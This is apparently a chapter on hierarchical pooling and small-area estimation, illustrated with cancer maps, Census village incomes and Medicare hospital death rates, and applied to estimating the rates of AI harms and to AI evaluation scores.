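In *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, Gelman and Price (1999) asked which counties would stand out on a map of American cancer rates. They invented true rates for the 3,082 counties, with an average and spread similar to those of real death rates from kidney and ureter cancer over ten years. The true rates did not depend on a county's location or population. They then simulated the deaths and highlighted the 10% of counties with the highest estimated rates.

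Population made no difference to the true rates, so a fair selection of counties would have averaged 80,000 people, the average for all counties. When Gelman and Price highlighted the counties with the highest raw rates, the expected average population was only 16,000, compared with 190,000 when they used pooled rates.

Raw rates put small counties at both extremes. At the true mean rate of 4.65 deaths per 100,000 people, a county of 5,000 would average about 0.23 deaths. It would have none 79% of the time, which gives it the lowest possible raw rate. A single death would give it a raw rate of 20 per 100,000, far above the cut-off of 11.2 for the top tenth.

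Pooling with a = 20 moves the estimated rates of nearly all small counties close to the mean. The cut-off for the top tenth falls to 5.0 per 100,000, but the county of 5,000 now needs two deaths to reach it. Its chance of being highlighted drops from 21% to about 2%, while a county of a million people has about a one-in-three chance. Each of these two counties has a 10% chance of truly belonging in the top tenth.

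These errors appear even though the model is exactly right, because a single number represents each county and we know much more about some counties than others. Gelman and Price also give the example of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in homes. Surveyors had measured few homes in much of West Virginia, so a map of pooled estimates would make the area look uniform and average. A health department might then leave it out of a campaign, even if some of its counties had high levels. Mapping statistical significance doesn't solve the problem either, because it favours the largest counties.

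One remedy is to plot several maps, each showing a plausible set of true rates drawn at random from the posterior. A county with no data should appear in the top tenth on about one map in ten, and a large county with a very high rate should appear there on nearly all of them. This method resembles the 10,000 simulated rankings of the fertility clinics, except that the draws come from pooled estimates. Gelman and Price thought such maps were useful for analysts but likely to confuse most other readers, and they knew of no satisfactory map for general use.

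A ranking of AI harms can mislead in the same two ways. Categories with little exposure will tend to fall at the top and bottom of a ranking by direct estimates, and in the middle of a ranking by pooled estimates, where readers may mistake unknown risks for moderate ones.

### Pooling in tests of AI systems

AI developers and testers already use hierarchical models, mostly to estimate how well a system performs. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The framework is designed partly for tests with fewer than 20 data points, which are becoming common because a single attempt at some tasks can cost hundreds of dollars.

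One of their examples compares two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on two sets of coding questions and two of reasoning questions. Pooling happens at three levels. The score on each question set moves towards the model's score for that domain (coding or reasoning), the domain score moves towards the model's overall score, and the two models' overall scores move towards a common mean. A low score on one set of reasoning questions therefore lowers that model's estimated score on the other. The data are success rates, so the statistical model uses a binomial distribution instead of a Poisson, but the weighting works much the same way.

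Each set had between 257 and 3,498 questions, so pooling hardly changed the scores. The hierarchy changed the overall average more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. Across all the questions, it got 78% right, mainly because there were more reasoning questions, while the hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains.

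The framework's third example has less data per task. Four models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, attempted 165 tasks from a test of AI agents about ten times each. Most tasks had a success rate of either 0 or 100%, which doesn't fit well with a model in which most tasks are of medium difficulty. Luettgau and colleagues therefore gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a shared beta distribution. This is the gamma-Poisson model's counterpart for successes out of a fixed number of attempts.

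*LearnLM* (2024), a study of Google's AI tutors, also used hierarchical regressions to pool people's ratings. The same people tried and rated each system several times, so treating every rating as independent would have exaggerated the certainty of the results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) instead presents a toolkit for small AI evaluations that relies on conventional intervals. It describes Bayesian methods as appealing for small samples but leaves them to future work.

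Pooling test scores is easier to defend than pooling harm rates. Two sets of reasoning questions test related skills, so a low score on one makes a low score on the other more likely. A low rate of AI-generated fraud is only weak evidence about the rate of self-harm encouragement, because the two have different causes and involve different people.

Test scores have the same difficulty when there are few units, though. In the first two examples, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior under which the standard deviation between domains is probably below 0.2 on the logit scale (the logarithm of the odds of success). Twenty answers are too few to outweigh that prior, though thousands can. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the estimate for a domain with 10 of 20 answers right would put only about 5% of its weight on the domain's own data. If the standard deviation were 1, that weight would be 83%.

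## Incomes of small American places: small-area estimation

The simple gamma-Poisson model moved every Scottish district towards the same value, whatever else the analyst knew about the district. In the 1970s the US Census Bureau had data such as house values for thousands of villages, but income figures from only a few households in each. In 1979 two of its statisticians, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot, published a model that combines both, and statistical offices still use it.

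Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, give the example of a survey designed to estimate income per person for a state. Officials want the same figure for each county, but most counties have too few respondents for a reliable estimate. Statisticians use the term small-area estimation for producing estimates despite this shortage. An "area" can also be a group of people, such as young women in one state, and some areas have no respondents at all.

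### Fifteen thousand villages

The federal government's General Revenue Sharing programme divided money among about 39,000 local governments, partly on the basis of income per person. According to the National Academies, the Census Bureau updated its income estimates every two years from 1971 to 1987, and stopped when the programme expired. Fay describes the difficulty of estimating incomes in small places in a chapter of the National Institute on Drug Abuse's *Synthetic Estimates for Small Areas* (1979). About 15,000 of the places had fewer than 500 people, and the 1970 census had collected incomes from only a fifth of the population. The standard error was about 30% of the income estimate for a place of 100 people and about 20% for a place of 225.

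The Bureau at first replaced the figure for each of these places with the average for its county. This removed most of the sampling error but treated every small place in a county as having the same income. Many sample figures differed from the county average by more than sampling error could explain, some by several standard errors.

Fay and Herriot instead predicted each place's income from up to three known figures: the county's income per person, the value of owner-occupied homes in the place, and the income on its residents' tax returns. The home values had no sampling error because the census had asked every household about housing. Within each state, they fitted one regression for places with fewer than 500 people and another for places with 500 to 999.

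### The model in two lines

For place i, the model is

yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ

θᵢ = xᵢβ + uᵢ

In the first line, the direct estimate yᵢ equals the true value θᵢ plus a sampling error eᵢ, whose variance Dᵢ the analyst treats as known. In the second, the true value equals a regression prediction xᵢβ from the known traits plus an area effect uᵢ, which is whatever the traits fail to explain. The area effects have variance A. The resulting estimate is a weighted average:

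estimate = wᵢ · yᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) · xᵢβ, where wᵢ = A/(A + Dᵢ)

A place with few respondents has a large Dᵢ, so its estimate relies mostly on the prediction. If the traits predict income badly, A is large and every place's estimate gives more weight to its own figure. For a place with no respondents, the estimate is the prediction alone, as *Estimating the prevalence of anemia rates among children under five* (2022) explains for districts in Peru.

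To estimate A, Fay and Herriot compared the predictions with the sample figures. They looked for the value of A at which

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)²/(A + Dᵢ) = n − p

where n is the number of places and p the number of regression coefficients. If the gaps are no larger than sampling error would produce, no positive value of A solves the equation, and A is set at zero.

They worked with logarithms of income, so an A of 0.04 means that the predictions are typically off by about 20%. The table gives their estimates of A for places with fewer than 500 people in four states. The brackets show the weight that the sample figure for a place of 225 people would receive.

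| State | County income only | County income and housing | All three traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | 0.036 (47%) | 0.019 (32%) | 0.017 (30%) |
| Iowa | 0.029 (42%) | 0.017 (30%) | 0.000 (0%) |
| Kansas | 0.064 (62%) | 0.016 (29%) | 0.020 (33%) |
| North Dakota | 0.072 (64%) | 0.020 (33%) | 0.004 (9%) |

Adding housing values made the predictions much better. When the predictions used only county income, sample figures based on a few dozen people still had to be given about half the weight.

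An invented Kansas village of 225 people has a sample income of $3,000 per person, and the prediction from all three traits is $2,400.

1. The standard error is 20%, so D = 0.2² = 0.04.
2. The weight on the village's own figure is 0.020/(0.020 + 0.040), or one third.
3. The logarithms of the two incomes are 8.006 and 7.783, and their weighted average is 7.857.
4. Converting back from the logarithm gives about $2,585.

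### A limit on how far an estimate can move

A regression can be badly wrong about one place, for example a poor-looking village with one rich family business. Fay and Herriot therefore used limited translation, a safeguard Efron and Morris had proposed in 1972, which kept the final estimate within one standard error of the sample figure.

For the Kansas village, one standard error below $3,000 is $2,456, so the rule leaves the estimate of $2,585 unchanged. If the regression had predicted $1,800, the weighted average would have been $2,134, and the rule would have raised it to $2,456.

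The safeguard adds little error when the model is right. For Kansas villages of this size, it would apply to about 22% of places and raise the expected squared error from 33% of the sampling variance to 39%, compared with 100% for the sample figures alone. The benefit is large when the model is badly wrong about a place. If a village's true income were five standard errors above its prediction, the safeguard would reduce the expected squared error from about 11 times the sampling variance, under the plain weighted average, to twice the sampling variance.

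In the same National Institute on Drug Abuse volume, Eugene Ericksen, who had developed the regression approach that Fay built on, objected to the limit. He argued that among thousands of places, some will have very inaccurate sample figures by chance, and the limit ties the final estimates to those figures. In his experience the regressions were considerably more accurate on average than the samples, so it made more sense to discard sample figures far from the prediction. This is good advice for reducing average error but not for finding unusual places, because a place that truly differs from its prediction looks the same as one with an unlucky sample.

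The limit is attractive for severe AI harms, but it does little when counts are very small. In an earlier example, a category with four incidents in a million conversations had a pooled estimate of 1.6. A count of four has a standard error of about two, so the limit would raise the estimate only to 2. A count of one has a standard error of about one, so the limit would allow an estimate as low as zero.

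### What the special censuses found

In 1973 the Bureau carried out full censuses in a random sample of places, 24 of which had fewer than 1,000 people. Fay compared the incomes from these censuses with three sets of estimates for 1972. The table shows the average error of each set, ignoring whether the estimates were too high or too low.

| Places | Sample figure | County average | Fay and Herriot |
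| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 with under 500 people | 28.6% | 31.6% | 22.0% |
| 7 with 500 to 999 people | 19.1% | 19.3% | 15.6% |

The new method had the smallest average error in both groups, but the evidence for it is weaker than the averages suggest. It was more accurate than the sample figure in only 15 of the 24 places, which could easily happen by chance. About 70% of the improvement among the smallest places came from two of them, Bryant Township in South Dakota and the town of Parrish in Wisconsin. The comparison was also indirect, because all three sets of estimates started from 1969 incomes. The Bureau updated them to 1972 in the same way, so errors in the updating affected them all.

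Fay's second check used many more places. He sorted them by the income on tax returns and combined them into groups of ten, which made the sample figure for each group fairly reliable. The new estimates were within 10% of the sample figure for 81% of the 212 groups, compared with 52% for the county averages. The test favours the new method somewhat, because its estimates already contain part of the same sample figures. Still, the result is good evidence that villages differ from their counties and that the method preserves much of the difference. The Bureau adopted the new estimates as the starting point for its figures for 1974 and later years.

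### How this differs from the Scottish model

Hierarchical models are the main tool for small-area estimation. *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (2024) points out that Fay and Herriot's model has the same form as the comparison of eight schools, a standard textbook example of a hierarchical model. The income example differs from the lip-cancer example mostly in the shrinkage target, the variances and the use of known totals.

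Shrinking estimates toward a regression's predictions weakens the assumption that the units are exchangeable. If the regression predicts more fraud than environmental damage, for example, the analyst only has to assume that nothing known in advance shows which prediction is too low. That assumption is easier to defend, but it depends on the regression including the right traits. Ericksen describes estimates of local unemployment that applied regional rates for each occupation, race and sex to the local population. They gave steelworkers in Youngstown, Ohio, and Gary, Indiana, the same unemployment rate, although more of Youngstown's plants had closed. Ericksen called such shrinkage "a decisive liability" for anyone trying to find places with unusually high unemployment. The later case of American hospitals also shows how much the choice of traits can matter.

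In the gamma-Poisson model, the mean determines the chance variation, but a survey's sampling variance depends on how the survey selected people and how much their answers differ. The analyst has to estimate this variance separately because, as Datta and Ghosh explain, a model with only one figure per area can't tell sampling variance from real variation between areas. The estimated variances are noisy, so analysts usually smooth them first, for example by fitting a curve that relates variance to sample size.

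Finally, area estimates should agree with any reliable total. Suppose a model's county estimates add up to 110,000 poor children, but a much more reliable state estimate is 100,000. The usual correction multiplies every county's figure by 100/110. The Census Bureau adjusted its county poverty estimates to state totals in this way, according to *Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates*, a page from the University of Alabama's business research centre (CBER). The correction fixes an error common to all counties but introduces one into any estimate that was already right.

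AI incident databases have no independent total, because the number of entries is only the sum of the same category counts. A national crime survey that asked people about AI-enabled fraud could provide one for that category.

### Where the model fails with very small counts

Fay and Herriot's model works with bell-shaped errors, which suit an average income better than a count of one or two.

Estimating the variance from the same few events causes a less obvious problem. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so an analyst might use the observed count as the variance. If a category's true mean, its prediction and A are all 4, the correct weight on the count is one half.

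| Observed count | Weight using the count as variance | Resulting estimate | Estimate with the correct weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 80% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 31% | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The analyst trusts low counts too much and high counts too little, so all three estimates are too low. A count of zero appears to have no uncertainty, so data on other categories cannot change its estimate.

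Taking logarithms worked well for incomes, but it cannot handle counts of zero, because zero has no logarithm. Slud (2003) reports that the Census Bureau's model for county poverty used the logarithm of the number of poor children in the survey, and discarded any surveyed county where the survey had found none. Leaving out the zeros makes the average too high. If every area has an expected count of one, the areas with at least one case average 1.6. Slud and Maiti (2005), in *Small-Area Estimation based on Survey Data from a Left-Censored Fay-Herriot Model*, developed a version that keeps these counties by treating a zero as a value below the measurable range.

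### Models made for counts

For rare harms it is simpler to use a Poisson distribution from the start. The regression then predicts each category's rate μ, usually through its logarithm so that the prediction can't be negative. If the true rates vary around the predictions according to a gamma distribution with shape a, the estimate for y incidents in exposure E is

(y + a)/(E + a/μ)

This is the Scottish formula with a separate target for each category. Suppose a is 2 and two categories each have one incident in a million conversations. If the traits predict 0.5 incidents per million for the first and 4 for the second, the estimates are 0.6 and 2.0 per million. If neither category had any incidents, the estimates would be 0.4 and 1.3. The analyst doesn't need to estimate the sampling variance separately or give zeros special treatment.

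A binomial version works for failures counted out of a fixed number of attempts. Suppose an AI system fails 2 of 40 tests, the failure rate predicted from similar systems is 10%, and the analyst gives that prediction as much weight as 20 tests. The estimate is (2 + 2)/(40 + 20), or 6.7%. For harms that occur once in a million uses, the binomial and Poisson versions give practically the same answer.

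### Official use today

The Census Bureau's child poverty programme is the best-known successor to the village estimates. In the early 1990s Congress required regular poverty estimates for states, counties and school districts. The programme's models predicted poverty from tax returns, food stamp records and the previous census, and combined the predictions with survey data. Rao (2001), in *On Measuring the Quality of Indirect Small Area Estimates*, reports that the Department of Education used the county figures to distribute more than $7 billion a year, although the survey had no respondents in many counties.

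Rao also describes a failure similar to the zero for Iowa in Fay's results. In the model for states, the estimated variance of the area effects could be zero, which gave the survey figures no weight even in states with large samples. A full Bayes analysis avoids this.

Others have extended the model across space and time. *The Two Cultures of Prevalence Mapping* (2021) describes a version that estimated child mortality within 35 African countries. Statistics Canada includes the original model in its production software, according to *Development of a small area estimation system at Statistics Canada*. The 2024 paper on calibration uses simulation to correct the intervals from fast approximate calculations, and demonstrates the method on monthly employment figures. *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026), which examines how much published estimates can reveal about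 individual respondents, still calls the model one of the most widely used of its kind.

### What could predict the rate of an AI harm

To use a regression target for AI harms, an analyst needs traits known for every category, including those with no incidents. The traits should also come from outside the incident database, as the tax returns came from outside the census.

Test failure rates are the most obvious candidate predictor. OpenAI estimates that its update to GPT-5 reduced undesired replies about self-harm in real use by a share similar to the reduction in tests. This suggests that changes in test results can predict changes in behaviour, at least for one harm at one company. The level of a test result is much less useful, because Anthropic's results for a single model varied widely between tests of the same harm. A difference between a privacy test and a self-harm test could therefore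 mostly reflect which test was harder. Bad replies also differ from recorded incidents.

Experts can score any category, even one with no tests or incidents. But the MIT AI Incident Tracker's two experts showed only fair agreement on severity, and predicting how often harms will occur may be no easier. Experts also read the same news that the databases draw on. If their scores reflect last year's incidents, a model that combines the scores with those incidents counts the same evidence twice.

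The number of deployments predicts the number of incidents better than it predicts the incident rate. As American driverless cars drove more miles, they had more incidents in total but fewer per mile. The number of deployments therefore belongs mainly in the exposure, which is the denominator of the rate. It could also help predict the rate if widely used systems are systematically safer or more dangerous than others, but two years of data on one industry isn't enough to tell whether they are.

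None of this evidence compares predicted rates for a whole set of harm categories with what happened later, as the special censuses did for incomes. An analyst could fit a model to incidents up to the end of 2025, predict each category's count for 2026, and check whether the traits predicted better than a single overall average. This would be difficult with so few categories. Fay and Herriot had more than 500 villages in several states. With seven harm categories, a regression on three traits and a constant would estimate four coefficients from seven counts, and almost any set of traits would appear to fit. Dividing each category by product or country would give more units, but most of them would have no incidents.

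A trait could also pass such a test without predicting how often each conversation causes harm. Popular chatbots attract more journalists as well as more users, so the number of users might predict next year's database entries very well for that reason alone.

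## Heart-attack deaths at small American hospitals: when pooling hid a real difference

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over, has published death rates for individual hospitals since 2007. Many of these hospitals treat only a few heart attacks a year, so Medicare pools their data with other hospitals' data. The pooled estimates made small hospitals look about average, but their patients were dying more often than similar patients at large hospitals. The error arose because pooling pulled every hospital's estimate toward the same value, called the shrinkage target.

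### One bell curve for every hospital

The death rates appeared on Hospital Compare, a website where patients could look up nearby hospitals. The site began with heart attacks and heart failure in June 2007 and added pneumonia a year later, according to *Publicly reporting risk-adjusted, 30-day mortality measures* by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. A team from Yale and Harvard developed the model.

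The model estimates the chance that a patient dies within 30 days of admission, which is about 15% after a heart attack. For patient j in hospital h, it is

logit(pₕⱼ) = αₕ + xₕⱼβ

αₕ ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

In the first line, pₕⱼ is the patient's chance of dying and logit again means the log odds. The term xₕⱼβ adds up the effects of the patient's traits, such as age and earlier heart attacks. The hospital effect αₕ raises or lowers the odds for all of a hospital's patients. The second line treats every hospital effect as a draw from one normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ. As with the Scottish districts, the fewer patients a hospital has, the closer its estimated effect is to the mean.

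Medicare turns the hospital effect into a death rate in three steps:

1. Predict the number of deaths among the hospital's patients, using the hospital's own estimated effect.
2. Calculate the expected number of deaths for the same patients at a hospital with the average effect.
3. Divide the predicted number by the expected number and multiply by the national death rate.

A hospital with 12 predicted deaths and 10 expected deaths would have a ratio of 1.2 and a published rate of 18%. The English funnel plots used observed deaths in the ratio, but Medicare uses predicted deaths, which pooling has already moved towards the average. If a hospital had only two heart-attack patients and both died, its ratio would still be close to 1.

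### A discovery or an assumption

Researchers had long known that death rates tend to be higher at hospitals that treat few patients with a condition. Ross, Normand and Wang (2010) found this pattern for heart attacks, in records of 734,972 admissions to 4,128 hospitals, and for heart failure and pneumonia. Yet Hospital Compare described nearly all small hospitals as average.

Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues investigated the contradiction in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship* (2010), using Medicare claims for 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. They compared the death rates from Medicare's model with those from an ordinary logistic regression, which doesn't pool. They concluded that Medicare's model underestimated how much worse hospitals with low volume (the number of heart-attack patients treated) typically perform, and recommended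 adding volume to the model.

Silber and Rosenbaum returned to the question with more data in a later paper, *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015). They and their colleagues ask about the average ratings given to small hospitals, "Is this a discovery or an assumption?" They answer that it is a mistake. The ratings came from an assumption. No single small hospital had enough data to contradict it, but the data from all small hospitals together did.

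A model can miss a pattern in its own data, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the true death rate at small hospitals is 10 percentage points above the mean, and each hospital's own data get 5% of the weight in its estimate. The estimates for small hospitals will then average only half a point above the mean. Hundreds of small hospitals may deviate in the same direction, but the model cannot use this to adjust its estimates because it treats each hospital's effect as an independent draw from the same distribution.

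The raw death rates at small hospitals were clearly high. The model attributed almost all of the excess to the patients, who were older and sicker than those at large hospitals, but these differences explained only part of it.

### A target that depends on volume

George and colleagues used 377,615 heart-attack cases at 4,289 hospitals from July 2009 to December 2011. They fitted their models to the first two years and kept the last six months for testing. The number of patients per hospital ranged from 1 to 2,782, with a median of 79.

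They compared Medicare's model with three alternatives. The simplest replaces the common mean μ with a target that depends on volume:

target = γ₀ + γ₁ · log(volume + 1)

This model becomes Medicare's when γ₁ is zero, so the estimate could have been near zero if volume didn't matter. It was −0.106, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to −0.096, so a patient's odds of dying are about 1.6 times as high at a typical hospital with 10 heart-attack patients in three years as at one with 1,000.

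The second alternative lets the target follow a flexible curve and the spread of hospital effects change with volume. Small hospitals differed more from one another than large ones did. The third adds the number of nurses and trainee doctors per bed, and whether the hospital can reopen or bypass blocked heart arteries. It also lets the benefit of a large hospital depend on the patient's age, and younger Medicare patients benefited more.

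All three alternatives predicted the held-out deaths better than Medicare's model did. Under the simplest one, the outcomes in those six months were about 900 billion times as probable as under Medicare's model. That ratio covers more than 50,000 patients, and the average gain in probability was less than 0.1% per patient. The ratio is strong evidence that the model should include volume, but it doesn't show where Medicare's model goes wrong or how badly.

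### Adding up the small hospitals

To find out, George and colleagues looked at the lowest-volume fifth of hospitals. Each of these 747 hospitals had treated at most 23 Medicare heart-attack patients in three years. In the six test months they treated 1,302 patients in total, an average of fewer than two per hospital.

Data from a single hospital this small cannot test the model. If a hospital has two patients, the chance that both survive is 59% when each has a 23.1% risk of dying and 51% when each has a 28.4% risk, so two survivors are almost no evidence for one risk over the other.

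With 1,302 patients, the evidence is much stronger. Medicare's model predicted that 23.1% of them, or about 301, would die, but 28.3%, or 369, died. Chance would typically move the total by about 15 deaths, so it can't explain a difference of 68.

George and colleagues then checked how much of the high death rate was due to sicker patients. They matched each patient at a small hospital with five similar patients at the 753 highest-volume hospitals. Before matching, the patients at small hospitals were older (84 years on average versus 78) and more likely to have dementia (22% versus 12%). After matching, the two groups were nearly identical on 27 recorded traits.

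| | Death rate at small hospitals | Death rate of matched patients at large hospitals | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% | 8.5 points |
| Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% | 1.5 points |
| Target based on volume | 28.4% | 20.7% | 7.7 points |
| Target based on volume, staffing and procedures | 29.6% | 21.0% | 8.6 points |

Medicare's model missed most of the gap. It predicted too few deaths at small hospitals and too many among the matched patients at large ones. Part of the second error probably comes from the first. When a model attributes the extra deaths at small hospitals to traits common among their patients, such as old age, it will predict too many deaths among similar patients elsewhere.

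The observed gap doesn't prove that small hospitals caused the extra deaths, because their patients may have been sicker in ways that the records don't show. George and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that whether a model's predictions agree with the data is a separate issue. Medicare's model used the same records and still predicted far too few deaths at these hospitals.

### Using the check elsewhere

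The same check works for any units too small to test one at a time. The analyst chooses a group of units that share a known trait, adds up the model's predictions for that group in a new period, and compares the sum with the actual total.

Suppose a model predicts an average of 0.2 incidents next year for each of 20 little-used AI products. An incident at a given product would be weak evidence against the model, because the model implies an 18% chance of at least one. Ten or more incidents across the group would be stronger evidence, because the expected total is four and a total that high would occur less than 1% of the time if the model were right and the incidents were independent.

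The analyst has to choose the group without looking at the new counts, because the products with the most incidents next year will exceed their predictions even if the model is perfect. The check can show that the group is worse than predicted, but not which products are. If one harm category is unlike all the others, there is no group to add it to.

### Nine hundred small hospitals change category

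George and colleagues also looked at how the choice of model would affect hospitals' ratings. They called a hospital's mortality high if its 95% interval was entirely above the national rate of 15%, low if it was entirely below, and average otherwise. The table compares Medicare's model with the fullest alternative.

| Hospitals | Model | Low | Average | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest-volume quarter | Medicare's | 0 | 1,116 | 0 |
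| Lowest-volume quarter | Fullest alternative | 0 | 210 | 906 |
| Highest-volume quarter | Medicare's | 32 | 1,047 | 20 |
| Highest-volume quarter | Fullest alternative | 57 | 1,038 | 4 |

This comparison uses direct standardisation instead of Medicare's ratio. Direct standardisation estimates the death rate each hospital would have if it treated every patient in the data. Medicare's ratio compares a hospital with the average hospital, and in that average a hospital with three patients counts as much as one with 2,000. Most patients go to larger and safer hospitals, so the average hospital is riskier than the hospital that treats a typical patient. Once the model accounts for the higher risk at small hospitals, using the average hospital as the standard makes every hospital's published rate too low.

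The new classification also has a weakness. It puts a hospital with three patients in the "high" group mainly because other hospitals of its size have high death rates, since three patients are too few to show that the hospital itself is worse than average. George and colleagues accept that a good small hospital may be unable to overcome its peers' results. They suggest publishing intervals so that readers can see when a small hospital might plausibly be excellent, but for 81% of the smallest hospitals, the interval excludes even the national rate.

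A better remedy, which George and colleagues also recommend, is to find traits that distinguish good small hospitals from bad ones. Until then, the group's death rate is useful to a patient who knows nothing else about a small hospital, but it is a poor basis for punishing the people who work there.

### The statisticians' defence of shrinkage

After criticism from Silber and colleagues, and complaints from hospitals and others, CMS asked for an independent review. A committee of six statisticians from the main American and Canadian statistical societies wrote it. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012) concluded that Medicare's method was valid and effective but could be better. CMS paid for the review through the Yale centre that develops CMS's hospital measures, but the centre didn't comment on the findings. One committee member, Sharon-Lise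 Normand, consulted for CMS on its hospital outcome models and co-wrote the 2010 study by Ross and colleagues.

The committee defended strong shrinkage with the example of a hospital that admits two heart-attack patients. Its observed death rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, but hardly any hospital has a true rate below 5% or above 25%, so publishing the observed rate would be a mistake. In 2006 a quarter of hospitals had fewer than five Medicare heart-attack patients, and the median hospital had 15. Ash and colleagues argue that when the true differences between hospitals are small, a method should remove most of the variation in the observed rates.

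This is a good answer to people who want no shrinkage at all, but it doesn't answer Silber and George, whose models also shrink the estimates for small hospitals strongly. Silber and George disagree with Medicare about what value to shrink those estimates toward.

The committee did report evidence that shrinking estimates towards a single mean has a drawback. In an unpublished comparison by Wolfe and Kalbfleisch, pooled estimates were more accurate on average than separate estimates for each hospital, but less accurate for exceptional hospitals, which is consistent with Stein's theorem. The separate estimates were also much better at detecting exceptional hospitals.

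Part of the dispute is about what the figures are for. CMS had asked the committee how to compare a hospital's death rate with the rate expected nationally for the same kinds of patients. The committee distinguished this from helping a patient choose a hospital. For example, a hospital with mostly low-risk patients might have an expected death rate of 6%, and one with very sick patients 16%. If both perform as expected, each has a ratio of 1, which doesn't show where a particular patient would do better. The committee thought it "unfortunate" that the website was called Hospital Compare. George and colleagues judge the model mainly by whether it guides patients to safer hospitals, which is a reasonable test for a website with that name.

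### Why volume is a troublesome predictor

Ash and colleagues made it a top priority to evaluate targets that depend on hospital traits, such as separate targets for small rural, large rural, small urban and large urban hospitals. But the committee wanted CMS to try other traits before volume, and gave three reasons for caution.

One concern is fairness to small hospitals that perform well. The committee suggests addressing this, too, by including more hospital traits, so that a good small hospital can have a better target than a bad one.

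Another is that volume may be partly a result of quality. Doctors and patients may avoid a hospital that has had poor results, which lowers its volume. Ash and colleagues thought that using volume from an earlier period would probably avoid this problem. They also preferred the number of beds, which doesn't change when patients go elsewhere for one procedure. George and colleagues later tried the number of beds in 2008, before their data began, and still found a strong association with death rates.

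The third objection is that low volume may be a sign of poor risk adjustment. Large hospitals supply most of the data, so the model may fit their patients better than those of small hospitals. If patients at small hospitals are sicker in ways the model misses, using a target based on volume will attribute the difference to the hospital rather than to its patients. This objection is the hardest to answer, because the matched comparison used the same records and would miss the same differences between patients.

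A trait that predicts one outcome may also fail to predict another. *Do small hospitals have lower quality*, a study of the English NHS, found that heart-attack mortality was 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points lower at hospitals with over 550 beds than at those with under 400. That is a large difference given the average of 5.3%. But size had no significant association with deaths from stroke or hip fracture, and mortality after emergency admissions in general was slightly higher at the largest hospitals. A target based on size would therefore help with heart attacks but not with strokes.

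The committee insisted that, wherever the target comes from, hospital traits should affect only the predicted deaths, not the expected deaths. Otherwise, Medicare would compare small hospitals only with other small hospitals. A ratio of 1 would then mean "typical for a small hospital", and the published figures would again hide the higher death rate at small hospitals.

### Longer tails and mixtures

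The committee also recommended considering priors more flexible than a single normal distribution. Under a normal prior, hospitals far from the average are extremely rare, so an extreme result moves a long way towards the mean even when it is based on plenty of data.

A t-distribution is also bell-shaped but has longer tails, and the lower a number called its degrees of freedom, the longer they are. Suppose the true hospital effects have a standard deviation equal to the standard error of one hospital's result. A normal prior then moves that hospital's estimate halfway from its result to the mean, however far apart the two are. The table compares the normal prior with a t-distribution that has five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation.

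| Hospital's result, in standard errors above the mean | Estimate with a normal prior | Estimate with a t prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

The two priors treat an ordinary result almost identically, but the t-distribution leaves an extreme one much closer to where it was.

A mixture prior instead allows for several groups of hospitals, each with its own distribution. Ash and colleagues suggest a mixture of three normal distributions. For each hospital, the analyst calculates one estimate under each group's distribution and averages them, giving more weight to the groups the hospital is more likely to belong to.

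As a simplified example, suppose 95% of hospitals have a true death rate of 15% and the other 5% have a true rate of 30%. Three hospitals of different sizes each have an observed death rate of 30%.

| Patients | Deaths | Chance that the hospital is in the high-risk group | Estimated death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 | 10% | 16% |
| 40 | 12 | 48% | 22% |
| 200 | 60 | over 99.9% | 30% |

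The mixture fully protects the largest hospital's result but hardly affects the smallest one's. The smallest hospital had three deaths among ten patients, which is only about twice as probable in the high-risk group as in the other, so its chance of belonging to the high-risk group rises from 5% to just 10%. Ash and colleagues warn that neither t-distributions nor mixtures make much difference for hospitals with few events.

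For such hospitals, what the analyst believes about the group matters more than the shape of the curve. If 50% of hospitals with ten patients were in the high-risk group, instead of 5%, the same three deaths would give an estimate of 25% instead of 16%. This is why a target based on volume corrected the estimates for small hospitals, but a longer tail would not have. The mixture prior used later for invented AI counts has the same limitation.

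Pooled estimates also vary less than hospitals' true death rates, and direct estimates vary more, so counting the estimates above 20%, for example, gives the wrong number of hospitals with either method. The committee suggested that CMS consider another set of estimates, adjusted so that their spread matches the likely spread of the true rates.

### Heart valves and star ratings

In *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings By Focusing On The Association*, Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020) tested the committee's idea on aortic valve replacement. They studied 115,084 Medicare patients who had the procedure at 1,166 hospitals between 2013 and 2015. After adjustment for the patients' condition, the odds of dying were 2.6 times as high at hospitals with fewer than 25 cases as at those with at least 125.

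They calculated each hospital's ratio twice, once with a single target and once with a target based on volume. They then used Medicare's method to give each hospital one to five stars under each version. The table shows the results for three groups of hospitals.

| Cases per hospital | Observed deaths divided by expected deaths, whole group | Median hospital's ratio with a single target | Disagreement between the two sets of star ratings |
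| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 25 | 1.90 | 1.02 | 29.1% |
| 25 to 49 | 1.37 | 0.98 | 8.5% |
| 50 to 124 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 10.4% |

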